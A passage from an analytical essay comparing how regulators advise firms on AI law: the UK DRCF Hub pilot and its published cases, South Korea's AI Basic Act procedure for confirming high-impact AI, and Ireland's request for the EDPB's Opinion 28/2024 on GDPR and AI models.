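One regulator led the drafting of each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it through its own internal procedure. In *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the DRCF's report on the pilot, the regulators acknowledge that they differed in how much risk they would accept. They also say they had not yet achieved their ambition of giving fully cohesive answers.

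For example, a company whose software analyses bug reports asked the Hub to confirm that businesses must manage security and non-security faults in the same way if they could cause outages. All four regulators replied in the DRCF's *Managing the impact of third party software defects on resilience* (2025), but each took responsibility only for its own paragraphs. The FCA wrote that the financial firms it authorises must manage both kinds of fault. Ofcom explained that telecoms law defines a "security compromise" broadly enough to include an ordinary software failure. These answers are useful, but they gave the company several sets of rules instead of the general principle it had asked for.

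Every firm that took part had to let the regulators publish its question and their answer. It could ask for anonymity, and it had five working days after receiving the advice to identify anything confidential. The regulators hoped that later firms would search the published cases before applying. But they did not publish the first case until February 10, 2025, ten months after the launch. Given how long answers took, the firms in the published cases had probably all applied before that date, when they could have consulted at most a sample answer.

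### Thirty applications and £1.27 million

The Hub received 30 applications during the pilot, mostly from small or very small businesses. It answered nine in full and helped another eleven in part. The remaining ten did not meet the conditions or went no further for other reasons, such as the firm losing touch. The regulators published eight cases.

This was a small number for a free service. Companies had swamped the European Commission's notification scheme partly to gain protection from fines, which the Hub did not offer. Publicity was also weak at first, but a later marketing campaign raised web searches for the Hub by 197 per cent and brought in more applications.

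The regulators aimed to answer within eight weeks of formally accepting a question. They took 93 to 169 days, or roughly 13 to 24 weeks. Even the fastest answer took longer than NHTSA's reply to Google, which dealt with many more provisions but needed only one agency's approval. The DRCF attributes the delay to the regulators' different approval procedures, unclear questions, the difficulty of arranging meetings, and guidance that the regulators were still writing. The staff saved some time by sharing early drafts with each other, which exposed disagreements sooner.

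The pilot cost £1,269,248 in total. Dividing this by the 20 applicants who received help gives about £63,000 each, but the figure needs some care:

- It includes £256,009 for setting up the Hub. Without that, the cost was about £51,000 per applicant.
- It also includes marketing, video production and the evaluation, which a permanent service might not need on the same scale.
- It counts partial help as equal to a full answer. If the nine full answers had absorbed all the money, they would have cost about £141,000 each.
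- It leaves out the time and legal fees that applicants spent on their questions.
- It gives no credit for firms that read the published cases, or for what the regulators learned about new products and about each other's rules.

Whether an answer is worth £63,000 depends mostly on how many firms read and use it. The regulators' report gives no figures for how many firms read the cases or changed their plans because of them.

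### The health forum's "best suggestions"

The DRCF's *AI and Online Forums* (2024) shows how far an answer could go. A start-up ran a forum where people with particular health problems could find each other and share their experiences. The last of its five questions was what responsibilities it would have if it used AI to make health recommendations to users as "best suggestions".

The system would choose suggestions by their popularity and by how similar users are to each other. If many members with migraine praised the same herbal supplement, the system might suggest it to a new member with migraine, whether or not it works.

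The CMA replied that consumer law would probably apply. If a suggestion falsely claimed that the supplement cures migraine, the firm would break the law even if nobody believed the claim. Other false information would be unlawful if it was likely to change a user's decision, and accurate information could be unlawful if the firm presented it deceptively. The law would probably require the firm to take appropriate steps against misleading posts, so it could not simply blame its members.

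The ICO pointed out that a popular post may rank highly even when it is medically wrong. It told the firm to write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people whose data a firm uses and how the firm will reduce them. The assessment had to show that AI was essential and that nothing less intrusive would do. The ICO also recommended labelling the suggestions as AI-driven and explaining that they came from trends or other users' experiences and were not professional medical advice.

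The CMA wanted users to have much of the same information, but it treated this as a probable legal requirement. It also wanted users to know whether anyone medically qualified had reviewed a suggestion. The ICO warned that consumer law would probably add requirements, but the firm had to combine the two passages itself, whereas a single author would probably have written one instruction about the label.

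Ofcom told the firm to assess the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom's guidance on children was still in draft, so it also gave the firm a timetable for that guidance.

The regulators left several decisions to the firm:

- It had to judge whether its reasons for using AI outweighed the risks to users.
- It had to rate the risk that its recommendations would spread illegal or harmful content.
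- It had to anticipate whether users would mistake a suggestion for medical advice.
- It had to decide whether a suggestion was a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, which would bring extra data protection rules into play.

The last of these is a question of law, and the firm could reasonably have hoped for an answer. The regulators may have lacked the technical details they needed, but they could have explained which details would matter.

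They also declined to advise on medical regulation, the law of compensation for harm, or the wider ethics, and referred the firm to independent lawyers and to other regulators such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which was not part of the Hub. These may be the most important subjects for a service that recommends treatments. The firm would need to know whether its software counts as a medical device, and whether it would owe compensation to a member who gave up effective medicine for the supplement. The CMA did mention that the firm could not use its terms to limit liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but the firm was not told when it would be liable.

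The start-up received a long list of duties but no view on whether it could launch. That may have been a fair response to a question about "responsibilities", but a decisor who is asked about a planned act normally says whether it is permitted.

### What a second forum could safely infer

The DRCF's conditions for taking part, together with the notices at the front of each case, limit the advice in these ways:

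- It depends on the facts the firm supplied and the law on the day, and it applies directly only to that firm.
- It is not a full examination of the product, an endorsement, or a substitute for legal advice.
- Any regulator may later take a different view, or take enforcement action against the firm.
- It does not affect the rights of customers or other third parties, and it does not "bind or create any precedents for any courts".
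- The firm may not suggest publicly that the regulators have approved its product, and without permission it may show the advice itself only to its lawyers and auditors.

Neither the first forum nor a second one is therefore entitled to rely on the published case. This makes the Hub fairer between competitors than the letter to Upstart or the tax ruling that favoured Remington Rand over IBM, but it also makes the advice less valuable to the firm that asked.

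A second firm can use the reasoning behind the advice, where there is some. The best example concerns a company that provides accessible digital services for tenants of social housing, including text formatted for people with dyslexia. In the DRCF's *Regulatory Considerations for Building AI-Powered Accessible Digital Services* (2025), the ICO explained that information about someone's dyslexia is health data, for which the law requires an extra justification. The company needs that justification if it records that a user has dyslexia, but not if it offers the format to everyone and stores nothing about their condition. Another company could sensibly apply this distinction to larger print for people with poor sight, because the ICO's reason is not specific to dyslexia.

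Other answers mostly repeat general guidance. The DRCF's *Ensuring Highly Effective Age Assurance on a User-to-User Service* (2025) concerns a planned platform where adults could share intimate images. Ofcom explained that asking users to tick a box is not enough to keep children out, while matching a photo to an identity document or estimating age from a face can be highly effective. But choosing a method on Ofcom's list does not guarantee compliance, because the whole process must be accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Another platform could have found most of this in Ofcom's existing guidance.

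A second firm relying on the advice also has to check whether the law has changed since it was given. In December 2024, the CMA advised the health forum under consumer regulations that Parliament had already decided to replace, and the new provisions took effect on April 6, 2025. The CMA expected its advice in another case to remain much the same in practice, but a reader of the forum's case would still have to look up the current law.

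Even a clear answer may achieve little if other people need not accept it. One applicant wanted to act as a data intermediary, a business that people ask to collect their personal data from other organisations. The ICO wrote in the DRCF's *Data Portability Requests by Data Intermediaries* (2025) that data protection law does not prevent people from appointing someone to do this. But fifteen months later, the UK government's consultation paper *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) reported that organisations holding the data cite legal ambiguity when they reject such requests. The government had collected its evidence in 2025, some of it perhaps before the ICO's answer was widely known. Even so, it thought that legislation would probably be needed to remove the uncertainty completely.

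### Eight cases that do not form a body of law

The eight cases in the DRCF's *Case Studies* cover subjects from financial advertising to online age checks. They do not appear to cite one another. The answer on data intermediaries, for example, refers the reader to statutes and to guidance from all three regulators involved, but to no earlier Hub case.

This matters because some of the cases raise the same question. In December 2024 the ICO left the health forum to decide whether an AI suggestion about a medical problem could count as an automated decision with a significant effect. In April 2025 it left the housing company to decide the same about an AI tool that might encourage someone to apply for a loan. In both cases a machine influences a choice that a person then makes. The ICO could have compared them and begun to explain when such influence counts as an automated decision. But it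 did not mention the first case in its second answer, and a third firm with the same question would have to start again.

The regulators seem to have reused some text. In its advice to the housing company, the CMA discussed integrating a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) into a small client's business. That fits the first published case, about a firm that connects small businesses with such models, better than it fits a service for tenants. If the CMA did adapt the earlier answer, readers cannot tell which parts of the reasoning it meant to carry over.

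The answers lack cross-references partly because they came close together, and the staff wrote several of them before any case was public. The disclaimers probably discouraged citation too, since a regulator that treats each answer as specific to one firm has little reason to discuss it in the next. But without cross-references, officials and firms cannot easily notice when two answers are inconsistent.

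### What the evaluation found

The DRCF commissioned an independent evaluation from a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, which drew on interviews, documents and feedback. The DRCF says firms reported that they understood the rules better, made decisions more confidently and saved time and money. One firm made Britain its priority market after receiving advice. The evaluators also praised how the four regulators organised their joint work.

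These results are encouraging, but they come from at most 20 firms describing a free service they had chosen to use. Nobody compared these firms with similar ones that had paid a lawyer or only read the guidance.

The evaluators found that some firms had expected faster answers. Others didn't know enough about the law to ask a useful question, so the staff began helping them refine their questions early on. A rabbi often has to do the same for someone who doesn't know which detail matters. The evaluators recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly, separating simple questions from complex ones, and making deadlines more flexible. They thought the best value would come from combining individual advice with other services, such as short "regulatory sprints" on a single topic.

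### From single questions to themes

The regulators largely followed the last recommendation. In October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first theme was agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 it invited views on a second theme, authentication and trust. The regulators still planned to give informal advice, but to put more emphasis on webinars and work on shared problems.

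This should spread the cost over more firms, and it suits questions that many of them share, such as when an AI suggestion becomes an automated decision. Both the health forum and the housing company needed to know that. But a general discussion of agentic AI may never reach the detail that decides a case, such as whether a company stores the fact that a user has dyslexia.

The DRCF also received £800,000 in October 2025 to build a digital library of regulation. If the library links each Hub case to the guidance it applied and to later changes in the law, it could fix some of the faults of the published cases. Bar-Ilan's database of responsa has similar links, but it benefits from citations that the rabbis supplied.

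The British government proposed a different remedy in the same month, a sandbox called the AI Growth Lab. Like other sandboxes, it would most help a firm blocked by a clear rule. The health forum's main difficulty was not knowing what the rules required, and a regulator outside the Hub was responsible for some of the most important ones.

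## South Korea's procedure for confirming high-impact AI

Unlike Britain, South Korea has a general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026. Before a firm offers an AI product, it must decide whether the product is "high-impact" and therefore subject to stricter rules. If it can't tell, Article 33 lets it ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm.

The minister confirms only whether a product counts as high-impact AI, which is a narrower question than the ones Google and Upstart asked. A firm that gets the answer it wants may therefore still be breaking another law.

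### Ten fields and a test of seriousness

The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that are in use in a listed field. A translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives ten fields:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
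- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

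The government can add others by decree.

The ministry's guidelines apply this definition in two stages. A firm first checks whether its system is used in one of the fields, and then whether the possible harm is serious enough. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm BKL, explains that the second stage weighs the nature of the rights at stake and how far the AI increases the risk to them. Firms may use numerical risk indicators but should not rely on them entirely. They should also consider the system's benefits and whether society accepts it, so two careful lawyers could easily reach different answers.

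### Two hiring tools

The fields describe what the AI does, whatever the firm's industry. A car-parts maker that uses AI to select job applicants is in the hiring field, as a lawyer explains in a column on the news site iNews24 (정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*). The lawyer contrasts a tool that corrects spelling in applications with one that scores and ranks the applicants.

Suppose the car parts maker receives 200 applications, and the spelling tool corrects each one before a recruiter reads it. The tool passes the first stage because the company uses it in hiring. It fails the second because it hardly changes anyone's chances, since the recruiter still reads all 200 applications and decides whom to interview. The tool is therefore not high-impact.

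The other tool ranks the 200 applicants, and the recruiter interviews the top 20. Both tools affect applicants' fair chance of a job, but this one in effect rejects 180 people. If it systematically undervalues some kind of experience, everyone with that experience loses out. This tool is very probably high-impact.

The company might reply that a human makes the final decision. According to the column, this probably wouldn't help if the recruiter simply copies the ranking, even if a person's name is on the approval form. A screen that has only an "approve" button may even count against the company, because it leaves a record that the review was a formality. Evidence that the recruiter read low-ranked applications and sometimes changed the order would presumably be more persuasive.

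Harder cases fall between these two. The spelling tool might also show recruiters how many mistakes each applicant made. One recruiter might ignore the number, while another might reject anyone with more than five, using the count as a score. Both use the same software, so the firm that sells it can't be sure whether it is high-impact without knowing how customers use it.

### Asking the minister

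A firm must tell users in advance if its product uses high-impact AI. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from another Korean law firm, it must also manage the risks, have a plan for explaining the system's results, protect users, put a person in charge of supervision, and keep records for five years. It must publish the main points but may leave out trade secrets. The ministry can order a firm to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won for failing to notify users.

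The ministry opened an online window for confirmation requests on the day the Act took effect. It instructs firms to review the product themselves first and to request confirmation only if they still need it. The review is a legal duty even for a firm that never makes a request, so the iNews24 column advises firms to write down why they decided a product was not high-impact, since otherwise they cannot prove they considered the question. Most of the reasoning about Article 33 is therefore probably in company files, where other firms cannot read it.

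A request must include supporting documents, such as an overview of the product and an outline of the training data. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the ministry 30 days to answer. The ministry could extend this once, by another 30 days, if it told the firm why in writing. Even 60 days would be shorter than any response time in the British pilot. But the column, written seven months after the Act took effect, warns that a reply takes considerable time and that firms should allow for this before a launch.

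The minister can also consult outside experts. In *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the law firm Baker Botts writes that the procedure "can draw on an expert committee", so the committee appears to be optional and the minister still makes the decision.

The legal effect of the answer is less clear. If the minister says yes, the firm has the duties of a high-impact provider, and if not, it can presumably ignore them, since the same ministry enforces the Act. But neither Shin & Kim nor the column mentions any protection for a firm if the ministry later changes its mind or a court disagrees. American rules on advisory letters usually state who may rely on them. A Korean firm would want to know the same before handing over its documents, and also whether the answer still holds after it retrains the model.

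It is also unclear how often firms have used the procedure. The ministry has released detailed figures about its help desk, but there seems to be no public count of formal requests or decisions, and no published confirmation with reasons. Firms may have little incentive to apply yet. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. A firm that applies and is told its AI is high-impact can also no longer argue that it had honestly concluded otherwise.

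### The help desk and its casebook

Firms have made much more visible use of the help desk, which the ministry runs with the Korea AI·SW Industry Association. The desk gives free advice but does not decide whether a product is high-impact.

| | Formal confirmation | Help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The minister, who can consult an expert committee | Specialists and lawyers working with the ministry and the industry association |
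| What the firm provides | Its own prior review, a product overview and an outline of the training data | A question by phone or online |
| Time for an answer | 30 days, with one extension of 30 days, under the draft decree | A target of 72 hours, or 14 days for difficult questions |
| Does it decide the product's status? | Yes | No |
| What others can read | Apparently nothing so far | A casebook of 20 common questions |

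The desk received 172 inquiries in its first ten days, according to the technology news site Digital Today, and answered online questions within 24 hours. In about ten weeks it handled 552 consultations, 262 by phone and 290 online. Companies sent about 69 per cent of the online questions, and nearly half of those came from large companies. Weekly consultations fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. The ministry took this as a sign that companies understood the Act better. Better understanding may partly explain the fall, but a new service usually gets a rush of questions at the start, and the grace period gave firms a reason to put the subject off.

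On March 31 the ministry published a casebook based on these inquiries. According to Digital Today, it gives an overview of the Act, answers 20 frequently asked questions, and provides longer answers grouped by type, including a group on high-impact status. An appendix has checklists that start-ups can use by themselves. The ministry had noticed that companies were less interested in the clauses than in how the clauses applied to their own situation. Because the casebook is organised around what many firms asked, it only partly meets that need and is closer to a short code than to a collection of responsa.

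By September the desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, and 117 about high-impact status (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). High-impact status is the one subject on which the desk cannot give a decision, and its share of the questions seems to have grown since the spring, although firms were asking fewer questions overall. In March the share was about 20 per cent. If that figure refers to the 290 online questions received by then, as seems likely, about 57 of them concerned high-impact status. About 60 of the next 171 did, or roughly 35 per cent.

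### Why firms hesitate to ask

Small firms worried about the Act before it took effect. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, an industry support group, only 2 per cent were preparing a plan to comply. Nearly half did not know the details of the law, and the rest knew of it but were not responding adequately. One start-up employee, interviewed for Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read. The ministry had released the final guidelines only the day before the Act took effect.

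Start-ups also disliked giving the government internal information about their technology. One representative told the newspaper that having a support channel and submitting material to it were "completely different matters", especially for a small company. The complaint was about the help desk, but it applies even more to a formal request, which must describe the product and its training data. The ministry lets firms keep trade secrets out of their public notices, but this does not help a firm that is reluctant to show them to officials.

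Others doubted the people who would judge their products. *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025), a Korea JoongAng Daily article, quotes a critic who said it was unclear how many AI experts Korea has and that there was little trust in the standards. Publishing decisions with reasons would be a good way to address these doubts, because firms could see how the experts apply the test. The guidelines give examples of systems that do and do not qualify as high-impact, but invented examples are usually easier to classify than real products.

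A firm can avoid the procedure by assuming that its product is high-impact. Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance told Asia Business Daily that start-ups were increasingly doing this from the development stage, to avoid building a product that the Act would later make unviable. This is as cautious as not touching any switch on the Sabbath, but it burdens a start-up more, since the firm has to write plans, keep records and assign a supervisor for a product that may need none of them. If many firms did the same, users would also see so many high-impact notices that they would learn little from them.

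The ministry has mostly responded to such worries with practical help. It offered the grace period and free advice, and said it would seek a budget to help companies pay for verification and impact assessments. Lee Jin-su, the official in charge of AI policy planning, said the desk was meant to reduce early confusion and that the ministry would use the questions to improve the system. In March the ministry decided to make the desk permanent and add legal and technical consulting.

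### Who counts as a provider, and whom the law protects

The confusion in autumn 2026 was partly about the seriousness of an AI's impact and partly about who has duties under the Act. At a seminar on November 16, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The Act covers businesses that "provide" AI, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. On that reading, it would not have to tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know about it can hardly challenge its result. Kang wanted the law to rule out this reading. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that she also found it unclear whether the Act's "such as" extends beyond hiring and loans to insurance pricing, automated investing and other personnel decisions.

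The same doubt affects the hiring example if the car parts maker built its ranking tool itself, since it could then make the bank's argument. If it bought the tool, a different problem arises. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that the ministry used its decree and guidelines to change whom the Act protects. Many businesses that deploy AI became "users", whom the developer must protect, while the people affected by the AI's decisions were overlooked. The car parts maker might then be entitled to explanations from the tool's developer, and the 180 rejected applicants to nothing. Confirming that the tool is high-impact would not settle whom the Act protects. Park is not a neutral observer, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union's approach, but the presidential council on AI has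 also called for amendments.

Business groups want narrower duties. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) summarises 19 requests that the Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry in October. The federation asked the ministry to treat in-house AI differently from commercial services unless the in-house AI is high-impact. It also proposed that a company that turns a general office tool into a high-impact service, rather than the tool's developer, should be responsible for managing its risks. The guidelines exclude AI used as a research tool, but drug companies could not tell whether this covers software that searches for new drugs or predicts their toxicity. The federation wanted them to have a single point of contact for getting the views of the health ministry and the drug safety ministry together, which suggests that an answer from the science ministry alone would not reassure them.

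The federation also complained that the ministry had still not issued its detailed notice on the duties of high-impact providers, seven months after publishing a draft. A firm could therefore ask whether its product was high-impact without knowing exactly what it would have to do if it was.

### Amendments in progress

The ministry set up a study group of about 50 people in late March, two months after the Act took effect, with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning its ideas into draft articles in September, and the ministry planned to pursue changes in the fourth quarter. The drafters are considering two or more versions of an article where opinions divide sharply (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*).

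안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* that members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3. One would expand the definition of high-impact AI to include AI that significantly affects job placement, task allocation or personnel management. This would settle part of Kang's question about personnel decisions by statute. A firm whose software assigns shifts would no longer have to argue about the words "such as", but it would still have to judge how much the software influences each decision.

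Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks that "significant impact" should also be defined in a statute or binding decree, because people will judge it differently depending on their point of view. The ministry is instead revising its guidelines on confirmation and on providers' duties, and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest (서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026)). A firm that receives a confirmation before then may have to check whether the answer would be the same under the revised guidelines.

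## Ireland's question to the European Data Protection Board about AI models

In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to AI models. The question came from a regulator, whereas in South Korea firms take their questions about AI law to a ministry. The Board consists mainly of national data protection authorities, so the DPC was asking its peers and would help write the answer.

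### Why one regulator asked the others

Article 64(2) of the GDPR lets any national authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission ask the Board for an opinion on a matter that is of general application or affects more than one country. Companies cannot ask, so the Board is unlikely to be overwhelmed by requests, as the Commission's competition officials were. National authorities must take "utmost account" of an opinion when they decide specific cases, and a binding decision may follow, according to slides by the Board's secretariat (EDPB, 2025).

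Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator for the whole EU. The DPC's *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024) explains that people in Ireland and elsewhere had complained about AI training, that national authorities already disagreed on key points, and that the Board had no common position. Hamburg's authority, for example, had argued in July 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data. If the DPC had decided the complaints alone, other authorities could have objected to its draft decisions, and the Board might have had to settle the dispute anyway. It made sense to ask first, although McCann FitzGerald's *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion* points out that the DPC had never before used its power to request an opinion.

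The Board has eight weeks to adopt an opinion, counted from the day the file is complete, and its chair can add six weeks for a complex matter. The file was complete on September 13. The chair used the extension, and the Board adopted its opinion on December 17, three days before the deadline.

This schedule left little room for outsiders to contribute. The Board usually publishes its guidelines in draft for comment, but an opinion is final once the Board adopts it. For this opinion, it "exceptionally" agreed to hold an online event on November 5 for companies, campaign groups, law firms and academics, with one participant from each organisation (EDPB 2024). Ireland's request cites the researcher Michael Veale's work on attacks against AI models, but Veale had to apply for access to the request, as he records in *Irish DPC Request on AI Models referred to in Opinion 28/2024*.

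Ireland asked four questions:

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data? If not, how can a firm show that a particular model does?
2. How should a firm that relies on "legitimate interests" to train a model show that this is appropriate?
3. How should a firm show the same once the model is in use?
4. If a firm trained a model unlawfully, how does that affect later use of the model?

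### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so the answer to the first question determines whether it applies to the model itself. If a model is anonymous, for instance, people whose data went into it cannot use the GDPR to have that data removed.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that a trained model is not always anonymous. Details from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and someone may be able to recover those details. Each model therefore needs its own assessment.

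Suppose a Dublin travel company trains a model on 400,000 customer emails to draft replies for staff. A regulator would first consider the model's purpose. A model built to give out personal data from its training, for instance by imitating a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. The company's model is meant only to draft replies, so the regulator would continue the assessment.

The regulator would then ask how likely it is that someone could extract customers' data directly from the parameters, and how likely it is that a query could produce the data, even by accident. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every customer, considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

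The company deleted names and booking numbers before training. But one customer had written that she was a harpist and that the airline had broken her instrument on the way to a festival in Oslo. If a tester types the first line of her email and the model supplies the rest, anyone who knows the festival can work out who she is. Suppose the same happens with 11 other distinctive emails. The 12 emails are only 0.003 per cent of the total, but the model still fails the test because it applies to each individual.

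A filter that blocks such output would make queries safer, but it would not stop someone who had a copy of the parameters. The company would do better to remove the distinctive emails and retrain the model using differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no single email affects the model much.

The regulator would then look at evidence of how the company chose and cleaned its data, whether anyone had audited the work, and how the model withstood known attacks, such as attempts to find out whether a particular person's email was in the training set. Passing these tests proves only that the model resists the attacks the company tried. If the company's records do not show that its measures worked, the regulator may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

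Whether a model counts as anonymous may also depend on who has access to it. Strangers who download a model can try many more methods to extract personal data than employees who use it at work, so regulators may expect less testing of an internal model. The travel company's model could count as anonymous while it stays on the company's servers and lose that status if the company published it. Even if the company keeps the model internal, it has to allow for the possibility that the model leaks.

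The procedure is fairly clear, except that the Board gives no figure for "insignificant". Even if retraining leaves only a one-in-a-million chance of recovering the harpist's email, the company can't be sure that it has passed.

### When legitimate interests can justify training

A firm needs a legal basis to use personal data. Consent is one, but a developer that trains on much of the public web can hardly ask everyone who appears there. Legitimate interests are another, and the Board confirms that neither ranks above the other. The firm has to pass three tests:

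- Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
- It must need the personal data. If a model that involves no personal data would achieve the purpose, the firm fails.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override its own.

The outcome of the last test is the hardest to predict. It depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, and the harpist probably expected only a reply from the travel company. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to change that. The company can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. For example, the GDPR lets people object on grounds relating to their own situation, so letting them opt out before training without giving a reason would count in the company's favour. A firm that collects data from the web could leave out sites whose owners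 refuse it.

The opinion doesn't analyse the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive data, such as health information, but it cites a 2023 ruling on them by the EU's Court of Justice. The ruling covers data that a firm collects as a set and can't separate when collecting it. If even one item is sensitive, the ban on using sensitive data applies to the whole set, unless an exception applies. Among 400,000 emails to a travel company, some will surely include requests for a wheelchair at the airport. The company could therefore pass all three tests and still break the law. A developer that trains on web pages has the same problem on a much larger scale.

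### What follows from unlawful training

The Board's answer to the fourth question depends on who uses the model and whether personal data remains in it.

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The firm that trained the model uses it, and personal data remains in it | It depends on the case. An order to delete the data would prevent its further use, and the earlier breach counts against a firm that relies on legitimate interests. |
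| Another firm uses the model, and personal data remains in it | Regulators will consider whether that firm checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the breach should not matter. The GDPR still covers any personal data that the user collects later. |

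The answer for anonymous models is the most definite. It is also the most awkward, because a firm could train a model unlawfully, make it anonymous and keep the benefit. Regulators can still act against the original training by fining the firm and, if proportionate, ordering it to erase the dataset or the model.

### Did the opinion settle anything?

The Board's opinion settled a few points of principle. European regulators are unlikely to accept a developer's claim that all language models are anonymous by nature, or a campaigner's claim that only consent can justify training. Firms that buy a model also know that they should ask how the developer trained it.

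On most other points, the Board leaves the answer to the regulators. The phrase "case-by-case" appears three times in the executive summary alone. Well over a year later, *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, an article by the German law firm Noerr, still described the law on AI training as uncertain and reliance on consent as barely workable.

The Board defends its approach in the opinion on the grounds that national authorities are responsible for investigating particular models, the questions were broad, models differ a great deal, and the technology changes quickly. These are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold for anonymity, but weaker reasons for not working through any examples. Ireland had called the issues "systemic, abstract and novel", and the Board answered in abstract terms. Discussing a real complaint might have prejudged an investigation, but the Board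 could have described two or three hypothetical models and said whether each was anonymous. Firms and regulators could then have reasoned from those cases to their own.

The opinion, which the Board addressed to the authorities, also gives no formal protection to firms that follow it.

Meta's plan to train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts was an early test of the opinion. Meta had paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request. After the opinion, Meta revised the plan to include clearer notices and an easier way to object. In May 2025 the DPC let it proceed but asked for a report on its safeguards. A German consumer group applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on May 23, 2025, drawing on the opinion to find that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Because the application was urgent, the court made only a summary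 assessment. France's regulator built on the opinion in more detailed recommendations for developers later that year.

### A proposal to put the answer in the GDPR

The European Commission has since proposed settling some of these questions by law, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer count as personal data for a firm that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A new Article 88c would state that firms may rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in training, which would help the travel company with its wheelchair requests.

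National governments in the Council of the EU have changed their minds about the training article. An April 2026 draft rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the position the governments agreed on October 21 includes a version of it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers already often rely on legitimate interests, so the article would mainly make a disputed practice more legally secure. The privacy group noyb called it "digital expropriation". The governments also decided to keep the present definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

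None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Even if the article passes, a regulator will probably still have to weigh the harpist's interests against the travel company's.

Article 41a of the Commission's package would have given a body other than the Board the authority to interpret part of the definition of personal data. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor asked legislators to delete it, and the governments did so. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) regrets the deletion because, it argues, the Board is part of an enforcement culture that resists any real limit on what counts as personal data.

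### The advice that Ireland gives in private

While the Board was considering Ireland's general question, the DPC was advising companies on specific uses of AI. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with firms including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok about roughly 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In most cases it responded with recommendations. According to a deputy commissioner cited in Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI made up 25 per cent of the DPC's dealings with firms, and generative AI made up 79 per cent of that share, or about a fifth of the total.

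The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes these talks as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that lets the regulator influence a product before launch. Companies may not always see them as voluntary, because the regulator also stresses that it is ready to intervene urgently when a firm has not sufficiently reduced the risks to people's rights.

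The most common problem was transparency, which came up in 72 per cent of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some firms had reasons for saying little; one that uses AI to detect fraud, for example, may worry that criminals will learn to evade it. The DPC told firms that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to tell people beforehand. It also objected to notices that are hard to find or that belong to features people don't use. The other main subject was legitimate interests as a basis for training, which the Board had dealt with in its opinion.

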